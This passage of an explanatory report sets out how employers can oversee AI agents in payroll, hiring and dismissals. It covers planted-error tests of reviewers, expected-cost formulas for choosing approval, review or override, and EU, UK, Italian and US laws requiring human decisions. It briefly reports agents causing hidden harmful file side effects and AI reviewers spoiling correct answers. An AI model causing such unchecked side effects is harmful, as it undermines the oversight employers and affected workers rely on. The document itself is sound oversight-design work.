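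The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A final payment of £900,000 would be easy to spot and would make the manager look better at checking than he is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a system that scores applicants' video interviews, where the harm to look for is a score below the applicant's real suitability. The employer should define the mistakes it wants people to find just as specifically before it plants any.

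Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure how often people catch mistakes. It didn't test whether planting errors improves detection, because each tester saw only one planted error. Planting might keep people alert by making errors less rare. If so, the measured rate may hold only while the planting continues. Using the results to punish people would probably encourage them to refuse more payments, including correct ones.

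The manager could also make fewer, larger decisions. The software could show him the supervisor's whole payment once, instead of having him approve the holiday balance, loan deduction and bank account separately. But putting all forty leavers on one screen with a single button would probably make things worse, because one wrong line would be easy to miss.

The software in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* works on a similar principle, holding an agent's changes to files until the user reviews them together at the end. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user. On 112 routine tasks, the software needed fewer interruptions and matched the usual success rate. A user could have rejected the three remaining harmful changes, but the results don't show whether a user would have noticed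 them. Anthropic's figures on plans and the earlier study of well-timed pauses don't show this either, because neither includes a count of the errors that people caught.

Researchers have tested two other remedies on people. Better information on the approval screen reduced unsafe approvals in the experiment with volunteers. Wilson and colleagues tested a form of bias training by having some participants take a five-minute implicit association test before reading any résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically reliable, so this is weak evidence that the test would protect applicants from biased software.

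Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing people how their approval rates change over time, but they didn't test any of these. A recruiter could also choose candidates before seeing the software's recommendations. Participants in the Washington experiment chose evenly when they had no recommendations, but that was for a different job, so it's unclear whether they would have kept to an earlier choice once the AI disagreed.

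For payroll, planted errors can provide much of the evidence Green asks for. The employer should decide in advance what detection rate it needs. If the manager catches only six of 20 planted errors even with a short queue and clear information, the employer should fix the software or add automatic checks instead of citing his approval as a safeguard.

Measuring how many errors recruiters catch is harder in résumé screening, because when candidates are similarly qualified there may be no wrong answer to plant as a test. The employer has to compare selection rates between groups over many vacancies, both in the software's recommendations and in recruiters' decisions. If the recommendations are biased, telling recruiters to check each shortlist more carefully is unlikely to be enough, and the employer should fix the software or stop using it.

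## Choosing a checkpoint by consequence, reversibility and cost

An employer choosing between approval, review, override and no checkpoint has to compare the cost of checking with the harm it is likely to prevent. A manager who catches 70% of mistakes is worth paying if mistakes would cost $3,000 each, but not if they would cost $2 each.

That harm depends first on how often the process goes wrong and how much damage each error does, including to the employee. If payroll software leaves $600 off the warehouse supervisor's final pay and she never notices, the company is $600 better off, so an employer that counted only its own losses would see no reason to check.

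*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends deciding before an agent starts work whether the effects of each kind of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. A wrong shift on a draft rota is reversible. If the supervisor misses her rent, the employer can compensate her for the late fee but can't undo the late payment. The employer can pause a bank file at any time before it goes out on Friday. Emailing a medical note to the wrong colleague is irreversible once the colleague has read it. Cancelling an agent's request may not undo its effects, since it doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. An employer should want more evidence and independent review before an action whose effects are harder to repair.

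Time also matters because a mistake may be correctable only for a short time, and some actions are too urgent to hold. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues for more autonomy when a decision can't wait for a competent review or when delay helps an attacker. For example, if someone reports that a criminal has taken over an employee's email account, payroll software should freeze changes to the employee's bank details at once and ask a person to review the freeze afterwards, since an unnecessary freeze is easy to lift.

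The employer also has to consider how sensitive the information is and how many people an action affects. A leaked diagnosis may do an employee far more harm than a leaked home address, even if both take the same time to report and cost the company the same.

### Small actions in bulk

Suppose timesheet software at a company with 2,000 hourly workers deducts 15 minutes from each shift for a break. At $20 an hour, each deduction is $5, and a manager who saw one would probably approve it. But if the workers don't get that break and each works five shifts a week, together they lose $50,000 a week. A rule that sends corrections above $100 for approval would not catch these deductions.

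The employer needs to know whether errors happen separately or share a cause. If each of 10,000 reminder emails has its own 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong. If they all use one template that has a 1% chance of being wrong, usually none will be wrong, but occasionally all 10,000 will be. The average number of wrong emails is the same, but in the second case someone can prevent the harm by checking one template.

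If each wrong email does $2 of harm, the expected loss from the template is $200. If approving the template costs $6, including the delay, and the approver catches 70% of errors, the expected total cost falls to $66. Approving all 10,000 emails individually, at $1.10 each, would cost $11,000.

For bulk work, the approver should see the rule or template, the number of people it will affect and the total money involved. The software can also stop when the total grows too large. Huang and Zhou (2026) call this "blast radius control" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* and recommend layers of limits, including caps on spending and on how often an agent can call other systems.

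The timesheet software could pause after 100 corrections or $500 in a day until someone reviews the pattern. Huang and Zhou warn that tighter limits also reduce what an agent can do. If an ordinary Monday brings 150 genuine corrections, a cap of 100 will stop the work every week, so the employer should check past volumes before setting the cap.

### The expected cost of each checkpoint

Let *p* be the share of cases with an error and *L* the average loss from an uncorrected error. With no checkpoint, the average loss per case is *pL*. If 2% of final payments are wrong and each error costs $3,000, the average loss is $60 per payment.

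A checkpoint reduces this loss but adds costs of its own:

| Checkpoint | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| None | *pL* |
| Approval | *c* + *w* + (1 − *d*)*pL* |
| Review of a share *s* of cases | *sc* + *pL*(1 − *sdr*) |
| Override | *m* + *pL*(1 − *qr*) |

With approval, someone checks every case at a cost of *c*, and the delay costs *w* on average. The checker catches a share *d* of the errors, so a share 1 − *d* still gets through.

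With review, someone checks only a share *s* of the cases, so checking costs an average of *sc* per case. Catching an error during review prevents only *r*, the reversible share of its harm. If the repair takes staff time, the employer can lower *r* to allow for it.

With override, *m* is the cost per case of keeping someone available to step in, and *q* is the chance that a person notices an error and acts in time. Override cannot undo irreversible harm that has already occurred.

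If the employer plans to have someone check every case, it can choose between approval and review with a simpler comparison. The cost of checking is the same either way, so approval is cheaper when:

*w* < *d*(1 − *r*)*pL*

The check should come after the action if the losses from waiting would exceed the irreversible harm that checking beforehand would prevent but checking afterwards would not. This assumes that the checker is equally effective before and after the action.

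### Three cases with invented numbers

The inputs below are invented to show how the formulas work. An employer would need its own figures.

| Input | Final pay | Timesheet correction | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Loss per error (*L*) | $3,000 | $200 | $2 |
| Cost of a check (*c*) | $10 | $2 | $1 |
| Cost of waiting (*w*) | $2 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
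| Reversible share (*r*) | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of timely intervention (*q*) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Cost of keeping override available (*m*) | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.001 |

The review row in the results assumes that someone checks every final payment and timesheet correction, but only 2% of reminders.

| Expected cost per case | Final pay | Timesheet correction | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | $60.00 | $6.00 | 2 cents |
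| Approval | **$30.00** | $4.80 | 111 cents |
| Review | $53.20 | **$4.01** | 4 cents |
| Override | $53.30 | $4.96 | **1.2 cents** |

For final pay, approval costs $12 per payment and prevents an average loss of $42. Review costs $10 and would catch the same errors, but the reviewer could undo only 40% of the harm, so it would prevent an average loss of $16.80.

Approval is cheaper than full review as long as waiting costs less than $25.20 per payment. If the payroll manager's queue makes one payment in ten late, and each late payment costs $300 in hardship and statutory penalties, waiting costs an average of $30 per payment and raises the cost of approval to $58. The employer would then do better to review the payments afterwards, or better still to clear the queue.

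The employer can also keep an override after approval. The manager's missed errors cost an average of $18 per payment. If the supervisor and her colleagues notice 30% of those errors in time, the total falls from $30 to about $28.34. The real gain may be smaller, because the supervisor may also struggle to spot errors that the manager missed.

Timesheet corrections are different because payroll can usually add missing hours to the next payment. Checking beforehand prevents only 21 cents more harm per case than checking afterwards, but the wait costs $1. Review is cheapest, but not by much. If each check cost $3 instead of $2, review would cost $5.01 and override $4.96, so the employer could reasonably pick either.

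The reminder result is much less sensitive to the inputs. Even a perfect approver would cost $1.10 per email to prevent two cents of expected harm. An override costs a tenth of a cent and prevents almost half the harm.

### If the checker misses more errors

The detection rate is often the least certain input. Approving final pay costs $12 per payment, so the manager has to catch at least 20% of errors to prevent $12 of the $60 expected loss. Below that rate, approval costs more than having no checkpoint. For approval to cost less than override in this example, the manager has to catch more than about 31% of errors.

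The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the payroll manager did no better, approval would cost the employer about $64 per payment and produce a worse result.

But a rough measurement may be enough to make the choice. In the earlier example, the manager caught 14 of 20 planted errors, so the plausible range for the catch rate was 46% to 88%. Approval would cost $44.40 at 46% and $19.20 at 88%. Both are well below the cost of override, so the employer doesn't need to plant another 80 errors before deciding.

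*READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a test of whether company AI agents are reliable enough to deploy, assumes a success rate for human review in its main analysis. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the same agent results with rates from 80% to 100%, the assumed rate largely determined which reliability targets were achievable. Even the 80% rate was far above what the people in Anthropic's experiment achieved, though that experiment used a different task.

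A checker can also make correct work worse, which the formulas leave out. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on two models' proposed solutions to spatial problems, 96 from each model. Broad review corrected two wrong answers and spoiled seven right ones from one model, and corrected six and spoiled four from the other. Payroll managers may spoil correct work less often, but it isn't safe to assume they never do.

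A checker can also wrongly change correct cases. To include this, the employer can multiply the share of all cases that are correct but wrongly changed by the cost of each mistake, and add the result to the cost of the checkpoint. If the manager wrongly changes 1% of correct final payments at $300 each, approval costs about $2.94 more per payment. The manager would have to wrongly change about 10% of them to cancel out the benefit of the checks.

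### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories have faced a similar choice about whether to inspect parts. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. If inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and fixing a defective part later costs *k*₂, inspecting every part is cheapest when the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting none is cheapest when it is below.

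In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays 30 cents to test each circuit. A bad circuit costs $30 to fix once it is in a television, so testing pays only if more than 1% of circuits are bad. The actual rate is 0.015%. Testing them all wastes nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits.

In another example, a department store spends 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. The break-even error rate is 0.05%. Mistakes occur in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should check every transaction.

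The review formula leads to the same rule. Each extra case costs *c* to check and saves *drpL* on average, however many cases the specialist has already checked, so if one randomly chosen case is worth checking, all the others are too. Review is worthwhile when the error rate *p* is above *c*/(*drL*). With perfect detection and fully reversible harm, the threshold becomes *c*/*L*, Deming's ratio.

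In the invented cases, full review saves more than it costs when the error rate is above about 1.2% for final pay, 1.5% for timesheet corrections and 79% for reminders.

Deming's version also assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that a bad part always makes the product fail, so every defect is found. Payroll has no such final test, and the supervisor may never discover that two days of holiday are missing. *L* therefore has to include the harm from errors that nobody finds.

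The rule also applies separately to each group of cases with its own error rate and loss. An employer might check every final payment that includes a loan deduction and no other final payments. Review would then be partial overall but all-or-none within each group.

#### Why sampling can still make sense

Checking a 2% sample of reminders can reveal a fault that affects thousands of cases. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the errors that the specialist corrects one at a time. Under the formula, the check therefore looks wasteful, since it costs four cents per email instead of two.

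Suppose the company sends 500 reminder emails each working day and the specialist checks ten of them. Normally about five of the 500 are wrong. Then the link to the equipment register breaks, and 150 a day go to people who have already returned their laptops. If she recognizes 70% of the wrong emails she checks, she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one on the first day. One error could be chance, so she should check more emails before she concludes that something has broken.

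The sample costs $200 over a 20-day month, while the fault does an extra $290 of harm each day. If the fault would otherwise run for a month, catching it on the first day saves about $5,500, so the sample would pay for itself if such a fault occurred at least once every two years or so. If employees complain on the first morning, the company may not need the sample.

According to SPC for Excel, even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, the factory should inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable. In a 1985 article, Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology in manufacturing, noted that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and no batches from periods when the process was out of control. Deming's goal was to improve processes until full inspection could stop, but in several of Papadakis's examples, full inspection remained necessary over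 a long period.

Correcting individual errors doesn't improve a stable process. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming wrote that for factory workers whose output was stable, "Fewer defectives can come only from a change in the system." He thought pointing out individual defects to them was costly and demoralising. Likewise, if payroll software regularly leaves out carried-over holiday, telling the manager to concentrate harder won't fix the calculation.

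Partial review can also be cheapest when errors spread. A wrong holiday balance, for example, might affect the supervisor's final pay, then her tax, then her pension contribution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with *a*, the share of actions that nobody reviews. With a review cost of *c*, a basic harm of *h* and a spreading factor of β, the cost per action is:

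(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

If β is zero, the all-or-none rule applies. If errors spread and the basic harm is less than the cost of review, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*), as long as that is no more than 1. In the book's example, the basic harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If a review costs $3, this policy costs about $2.22 per action, only slightly less than the $2.28 for no review, while full review costs $3. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error.

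Tiredness has a similar effect. If the specialist's detection rate falls as her queue grows, checking the hundredth case is worth less than checking the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that at high volume, approving every action can catch fewer errors than auditing a sample, provided the agent works within firm limits.

### Sorting rules in practice

Few employers can estimate eight inputs for every action that an agent might take, so most will need a simpler way to sort them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe one for a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Developers label each type of action in advance:

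- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The agent must ask the user.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether to ask the user.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page. The agent goes ahead.

The middle category is useful because the same click can open a menu or send a payment. But if the model wrongly treats a payment as harmless, the user is never asked to approve it. Employers should therefore test the model with known mistakes, as they would test a person.

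AWS adds the size of the risk as a criterion. It puts low-risk, reversible actions in an "autonomous" tier and high-risk or irreversible actions in an "approve" tier. Medium-risk actions fall in a "notify" tier, where they proceed with an operator's knowledge. The operator can override these actions only if there is time to stop or undo them. AWS also recommends having software reject clear rule violations first.

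Here is one way to apply the two systems to payroll, alongside the cheapest choice from the invented figures:

| Action | Mozannar and colleagues | AWS | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send final pay | Ask the user | Approve | Approval |
| Correct a timesheet | A model decides | Notify | Full review |
| Send a laptop reminder | Ask the user | Approve | Override |

Read literally, both systems would require approval for every reminder email, because an email can't be unsent. Each approval would cost $1.11 and prevent two cents of harm. An employer should exempt irreversible actions that do very little harm, or approve the reminder template once.

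Huang and Zhou's approval system considers both reversibility and impact. It first blocks anything on a "deny" list, then lets through anything on an "allow" list, and sends whatever remains to a person. If one payroll rule allows payments below £500 and another forbids payments to unverified accounts, checking the deny list first should stop a £200 payment to an unverified account. They warn that a crude classification will hold up safe actions, while a very detailed one becomes a burden to maintain.

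The payroll table leaves out sensitivity, one of the three factors in the Singapore Consensus, along with risk and reversibility. An agent might treat opening an employee's medical file as harmless because it changes nothing in the file, but the employee may care a great deal about who has seen it. The Singapore Consensus gives no formula for weighing the three factors, so two employers could follow it and reach different answers.

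Reid and colleagues would also have a person review any action that is new, affects someone outside the organisation, or leaves the agent with low confidence. If this produces more requests than reviewers can handle, they recommend slowing the process, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers, all of which take money or time.

Some sorting rules relax approval as an agent proves reliable. The Singapore Consensus supports this, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates how many approvals it might take. In the paper's scheme, an agent needs an unbroken run of clean approvals for each kind of action, and one rejection resets the count. An agent that errs at the rate the operator will tolerate would need an average of 202 approvals to earn autonomy in writing documentation and 965 in changing business logic. At forty leavers a month, with one approval each, 965 approvals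 would take about two years.

Some actions never qualify under that system, because a clean record can be evidence that *p* is low but doesn't make an irreversible action easier to undo.

### What expected cost leaves out

A low average error rate can conceal a high rate for a small group. Suppose the software improves until only 0.5% of final payments are wrong. Approval would then cost $16.50 per payment, compared with $15 for no checkpoint, so the employer might drop it. But the software could be wrong for 15% of leavers who took parental leave that year and only 0.2% of everyone else. If those who took parental leave make up 2% of leavers, the overall error rate is still about 0.5%, but each of them faces an expected loss of $450.

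Keeping approval for that group would be both cheaper and fairer, but the cheapest policy is sometimes unfair. If the employer measures loss only in dollars, a $3,000 error in a director's bonus counts ten times as much as a $300 error in a packer's wages, even though the smaller error may leave the packer unable to buy food. The employer can give more weight to losses that cause hardship, but someone has to decide how much.

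Dignity can justify a checkpoint even when the error rate is zero. Suppose software could identify exactly which employees a company had grounds to dismiss. Under the formula, the company would need no checkpoint, but an employee might still reasonably expect a person to hear her side before she loses her job. Some laws require human involvement in decisions like this, regardless of cost.

People also need a practical way to challenge a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier that the affected person can use to dispute it without access to the agent's controls. A former employee who thinks her final pay is wrong should be able to quote a reference number and reach someone who can look into it, even though she no longer has a company login.

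The formulas treat each month separately, so they also leave out the gradual loss of skill. If the payroll specialist stops calculating final pay herself, she may become worse at spotting a wrong calculation. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions to people partly for this reason. Doing so has an immediate cost, but the benefit may come years later, when the software fails.

Rare disasters are the hardest risks to price. Suppose a payment run has a one-in-100,000 chance of sending $2 million to a fraudster. This adds only $20 to the expected cost of each run, but a company that would go bankrupt from the loss shouldn't treat the risk like a $20 fee. The company probably doesn't know the real chance either, because a few hundred clean runs are too few to tell whether it is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $200. The company should instead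 cap the total that software can pay without approval at an amount it could afford to lose.

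## Where the law requires a human decision

For some decisions, the law specifies which human checkpoint an employer must use, regardless of the employer's estimate of the costs. Most of these laws cover decisions that take away someone's work, such as dismissing a worker or suspending their account, and few affect ordinary payroll. Some already apply in December 2026, while others start in 2027 or later.

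### Couriers and drivers in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires all three types of checkpoint. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Food delivery and taxi apps are the best-known examples, but Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) also mentions cleaning, care work and translation. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees.

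A delivery app's software might flag a courier for possible fraud because she often stops for ten minutes on the way to customers. Under Article 10(5), a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate her account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". This is an approval checkpoint, and her account stays open until a person decides. The article makes no exception for emergencies, so a platform needs someone on duty whenever it wants to be able to suspend accounts, including at night.

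Article 10(2) requires the platform to have enough staff overseeing its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job, which should make them less afraid of being blamed for an override.

Article 11 adds review. If the platform suspends the courier, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and name a contact person who can discuss them with her. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks from receiving her request to send a written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of having made it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. (Article 11 leaves out some self-employed people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation.)

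The two periods start on different days. If the platform suspends the courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it must reply by 24 March but must correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March. A platform that always takes the full two weeks to reply will therefore often miss the correction deadline.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. This can uncover faults that a check of one case would miss. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders for missing work, even if they were ill or on strike. A check of one rider's record would have shown a correctly logged missed shift, because the fault was in the rule that penalised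 absences regardless of the reason.

Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If that is right, many of them lost income before a review cleared them, which is a good argument for having a person decide before a worker is deactivated. But the survey doesn't show how many wrongful deactivations a person would have stopped.

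#### After the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). The Hungarian news site 444 listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét szolgáló uniós előírásoknak* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft.

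Some of the delay reflects real legal problems. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell cite a January 2026 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court that a delivery area run entirely through an app can't have its own works council, the usual body for consulting German employees. Germany will have to find another way to consult couriers about the software that manages them.

The European Commission can send a formal warning to governments that are late in adopting EU rules, and then take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for adopting whistleblower protections late. But until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce Article 10(5) against a private company, though she can use the EU's data protection law.

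### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. Suppose the warehouse's attendance software can't read the calendar where staff record shift swaps. It counts the packer as absent from three shifts that colleagues worked for her, and sends her a dismissal email without anyone having looked at her case.

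Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person affected must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and challenge the decision. In practice, a human must approve these decisions by default, but under an exception the employer can offer human review on request instead.

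Review on request only helps people who know they can ask for it. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention (reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

The same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low. The drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator, CNIL, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, and CNIL worked on it with the Dutch regulator.

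Uber is appealing the fine. A spokesperson called it disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to the Reuters report on Euronext. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but even a few days may matter to a driver who depends on the app to pay rent.

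The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the maximum is 4%. The Platform Work Directive sets the same maximum for platforms that break its rules on automated decisions. The regulator found that nobody had been involved at all, so the case doesn't settle how much a person has to do when an employer does include human involvement.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. As of August 2026 this was still a proposal.

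The United Kingdom has loosened its version of this requirement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, the UK has moved from approval to review. If the warehouse were in Leeds, data protection law would allow its software to dismiss the packer before a manager looked at her case, though she might still have a claim for unfair dismissal.

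### Italy's decree and the AI Act

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 has applied since 23 October 2026 to any employer that uses AI, not only to platforms. As Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) explains, Article 41 forbids employers to rely solely on automated processing for final decisions about hiring, changes to employment, termination, discipline or performance assessment. A person has to make an "effective and independent" decision. Employees can't waive this requirement, so employers can't rely on the GDPR's exception for consent.

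A decision that breaks the rule is void, so if an Italian warehouse let AI dismiss the packer, the dismissal would have no legal effect. This would help her more than a fine paid to a regulator. She can also ask for an explanation of how far the AI contributed to a decision and the main factors it used, and a person must be involved in providing it.

The decree leaves out recruitment and candidate selection, even when the software stops someone from reaching the next stage. An employer therefore needs a person to decide which of three finalists to hire, but Article 41 doesn't require anyone to check the 200 applicants the software rejected earlier. The GDPR still protects those applicants. The exclusion matters because the software may have unfairly rejected many people before the final stage.

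The EU's AI Act will add override duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used to recruit, promote or dismiss people or to monitor their performance. Employers will have to give the override powers in Article 14, described earlier, to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. They will apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The Act requires that someone be able to step in, but it doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. In Italy, an employer that uses AI to recommend dismissals therefore needs approval under the decree now, and will also need someone with the power to override the AI under the Act from December 2027.

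### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) has the final text, which differs from earlier versions in several important ways.

The Act covers systems that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that supports or replaces a human decision. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

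In California, then, a manager would have to check the recommendation to dismiss the packer before the warehouse acted on it, which is an approval checkpoint. When the warehouse tells her she has lost her job, it must also tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the Act wouldn't give her a right to have the decision reconsidered.

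The manager's check could still be weak. He may corroborate the recommendation with either the data behind it or other information, such as personnel files and interviews. If he opens the attendance record, he will find the same three absences that led to the wrong recommendation. He would have to look at the swap calendar or speak to the packer to find the mistake. The final text doesn't mention the independent evaluation that Mondaq described while the bill was still in the legislature.

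#### Objections from employers and workers

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He agreed that these systems could harm workers, but said the bill required notices even for innocuous tools and restricted employers' use of software too broadly. Employers were also concerned about cost and paperwork. A company that used software to arrange shifts, for example, might have had to notify all its staff even if the software had never harmed anyone.

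The legislature narrowed SB 947 before passing it. Early versions required notice whenever software assisted in a decision, but the final Act requires it only when the employer primarily relied on the software. Early versions also entitled workers to a copy of their last 12 months of data, which the final Act replaces with a description. The legislature changed "worker" to "employee" and removed account deactivations from the main rules, which leaves out drivers who work for apps as independent contractors. It also removed workers' right to sue for damages under the Act.

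National Law Review's guide for employers warns of new procedures and a greater risk of litigation. The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", so nobody yet knows how it applies to a manager who sees a risk score of 92, reads two pages of the personnel file and agrees with the score. If the other side shows in court that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will probably have someone corroborate every dismissal in which software played a part.

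Workers' advocates think the narrowing went too far. The main complaint in National Law Review's commentary from the workers' side is that employees can't sue under the Act for lost wages or emotional distress. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it instead, and the penalty is $500 per violation. A packer who earns $20 an hour loses more than that in one 40-hour week out of work ($800), and she doesn't receive the penalty as compensation.

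The total penalty could still be large for an employer that dismisses hundreds of people this way. Prosecutors can seek punitive damages, and employees may be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf under another California law. A federal bill would go further by letting workers sue for actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, but it has little support in Congress.

The Act doesn't apply where a collective agreement clearly waives it, sets out wages and working conditions, and includes its own protections for employees against algorithmic management.

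### Laws that start with a notice

Several other American rules require employers to tell people about automated decisions, and some add a right to human review. According to National Law Review's comparison, state laws differ mainly in how much human involvement exempts a decision.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring, assigning work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. Employers must give notice and, unless an exception applies, let people opt out.

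An employer can avoid these duties by adding a real approval checkpoint. The regulations require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on every recommendation doesn't meet that standard, so the employer would still have to give staff the notice.

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, also applies from 1 January 2027. It covers important decisions that technology "materially influences", even if a person makes the final choice. The employer has to notify people when they first deal with the system, and again within 30 days of a decision that goes against them. They can then correct inaccurate data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Most cases never reach this checkpoint because someone has to ask for it.

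If the warehouse were in Colorado, the packer could point out that the software had missed her three shift swaps, have the record corrected and ask someone to reconsider her dismissal. But she might already have been out of work for a month by the time the notice arrived.

Connecticut's law has applied since 1 October 2026 and covers technology that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. California's anti-discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, go further and cover software that merely facilitates a decision, so adding a person to the process doesn't free the employer from responsibility for a discriminatory system. Evidence that the employer tested the system for bias and acted on the results can help its defence.

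### What counts as meaningful involvement

The laws use different words for what the person has to do. Italy requires an effective and independent decision, and California's SB 947 requires corroboration. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires only that a human being take the decision, and does not specify what they must look at first. In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

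The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed answer in its draft guide *Meaningful Human Intervention*, published in March 2025. The guide drew on research, existing guidelines, some court decisions and the experience of the regulator's staff. For intervention to count as meaningful, the draft required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted.

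The final version followed in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it covers four areas:

- **The person.** Assessors should understand AI well enough to question the output, and should consider relevant facts that the algorithm didn't.
- **The screen.** It should present information clearly and in context, in a way that discourages automation bias.
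- **The process.** Assessors need manageable workloads, a check at the right time and genuine power to override.
- **The organisation.** It should have written policies, train its assessors and monitor figures such as how often they override the algorithm.

If the warehouse followed this guidance, the manager would see the dates, the swap calendar and the packer's own account alongside "three absences, dismiss", and would have time to read them. The guidance concerns Article 22 but isn't itself law, so a court could set a higher or lower standard. Still, a Dutch employer that ignored it would struggle to convince the regulator that its checks were meaningful.

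Override rates are a weak measure of how carefully a manager checks recommendations, and a manager who knows that overrides are counted might reject a few sound recommendations to look independent. The employer would learn more by planting faulty recommendations and seeing how many the manager catches.

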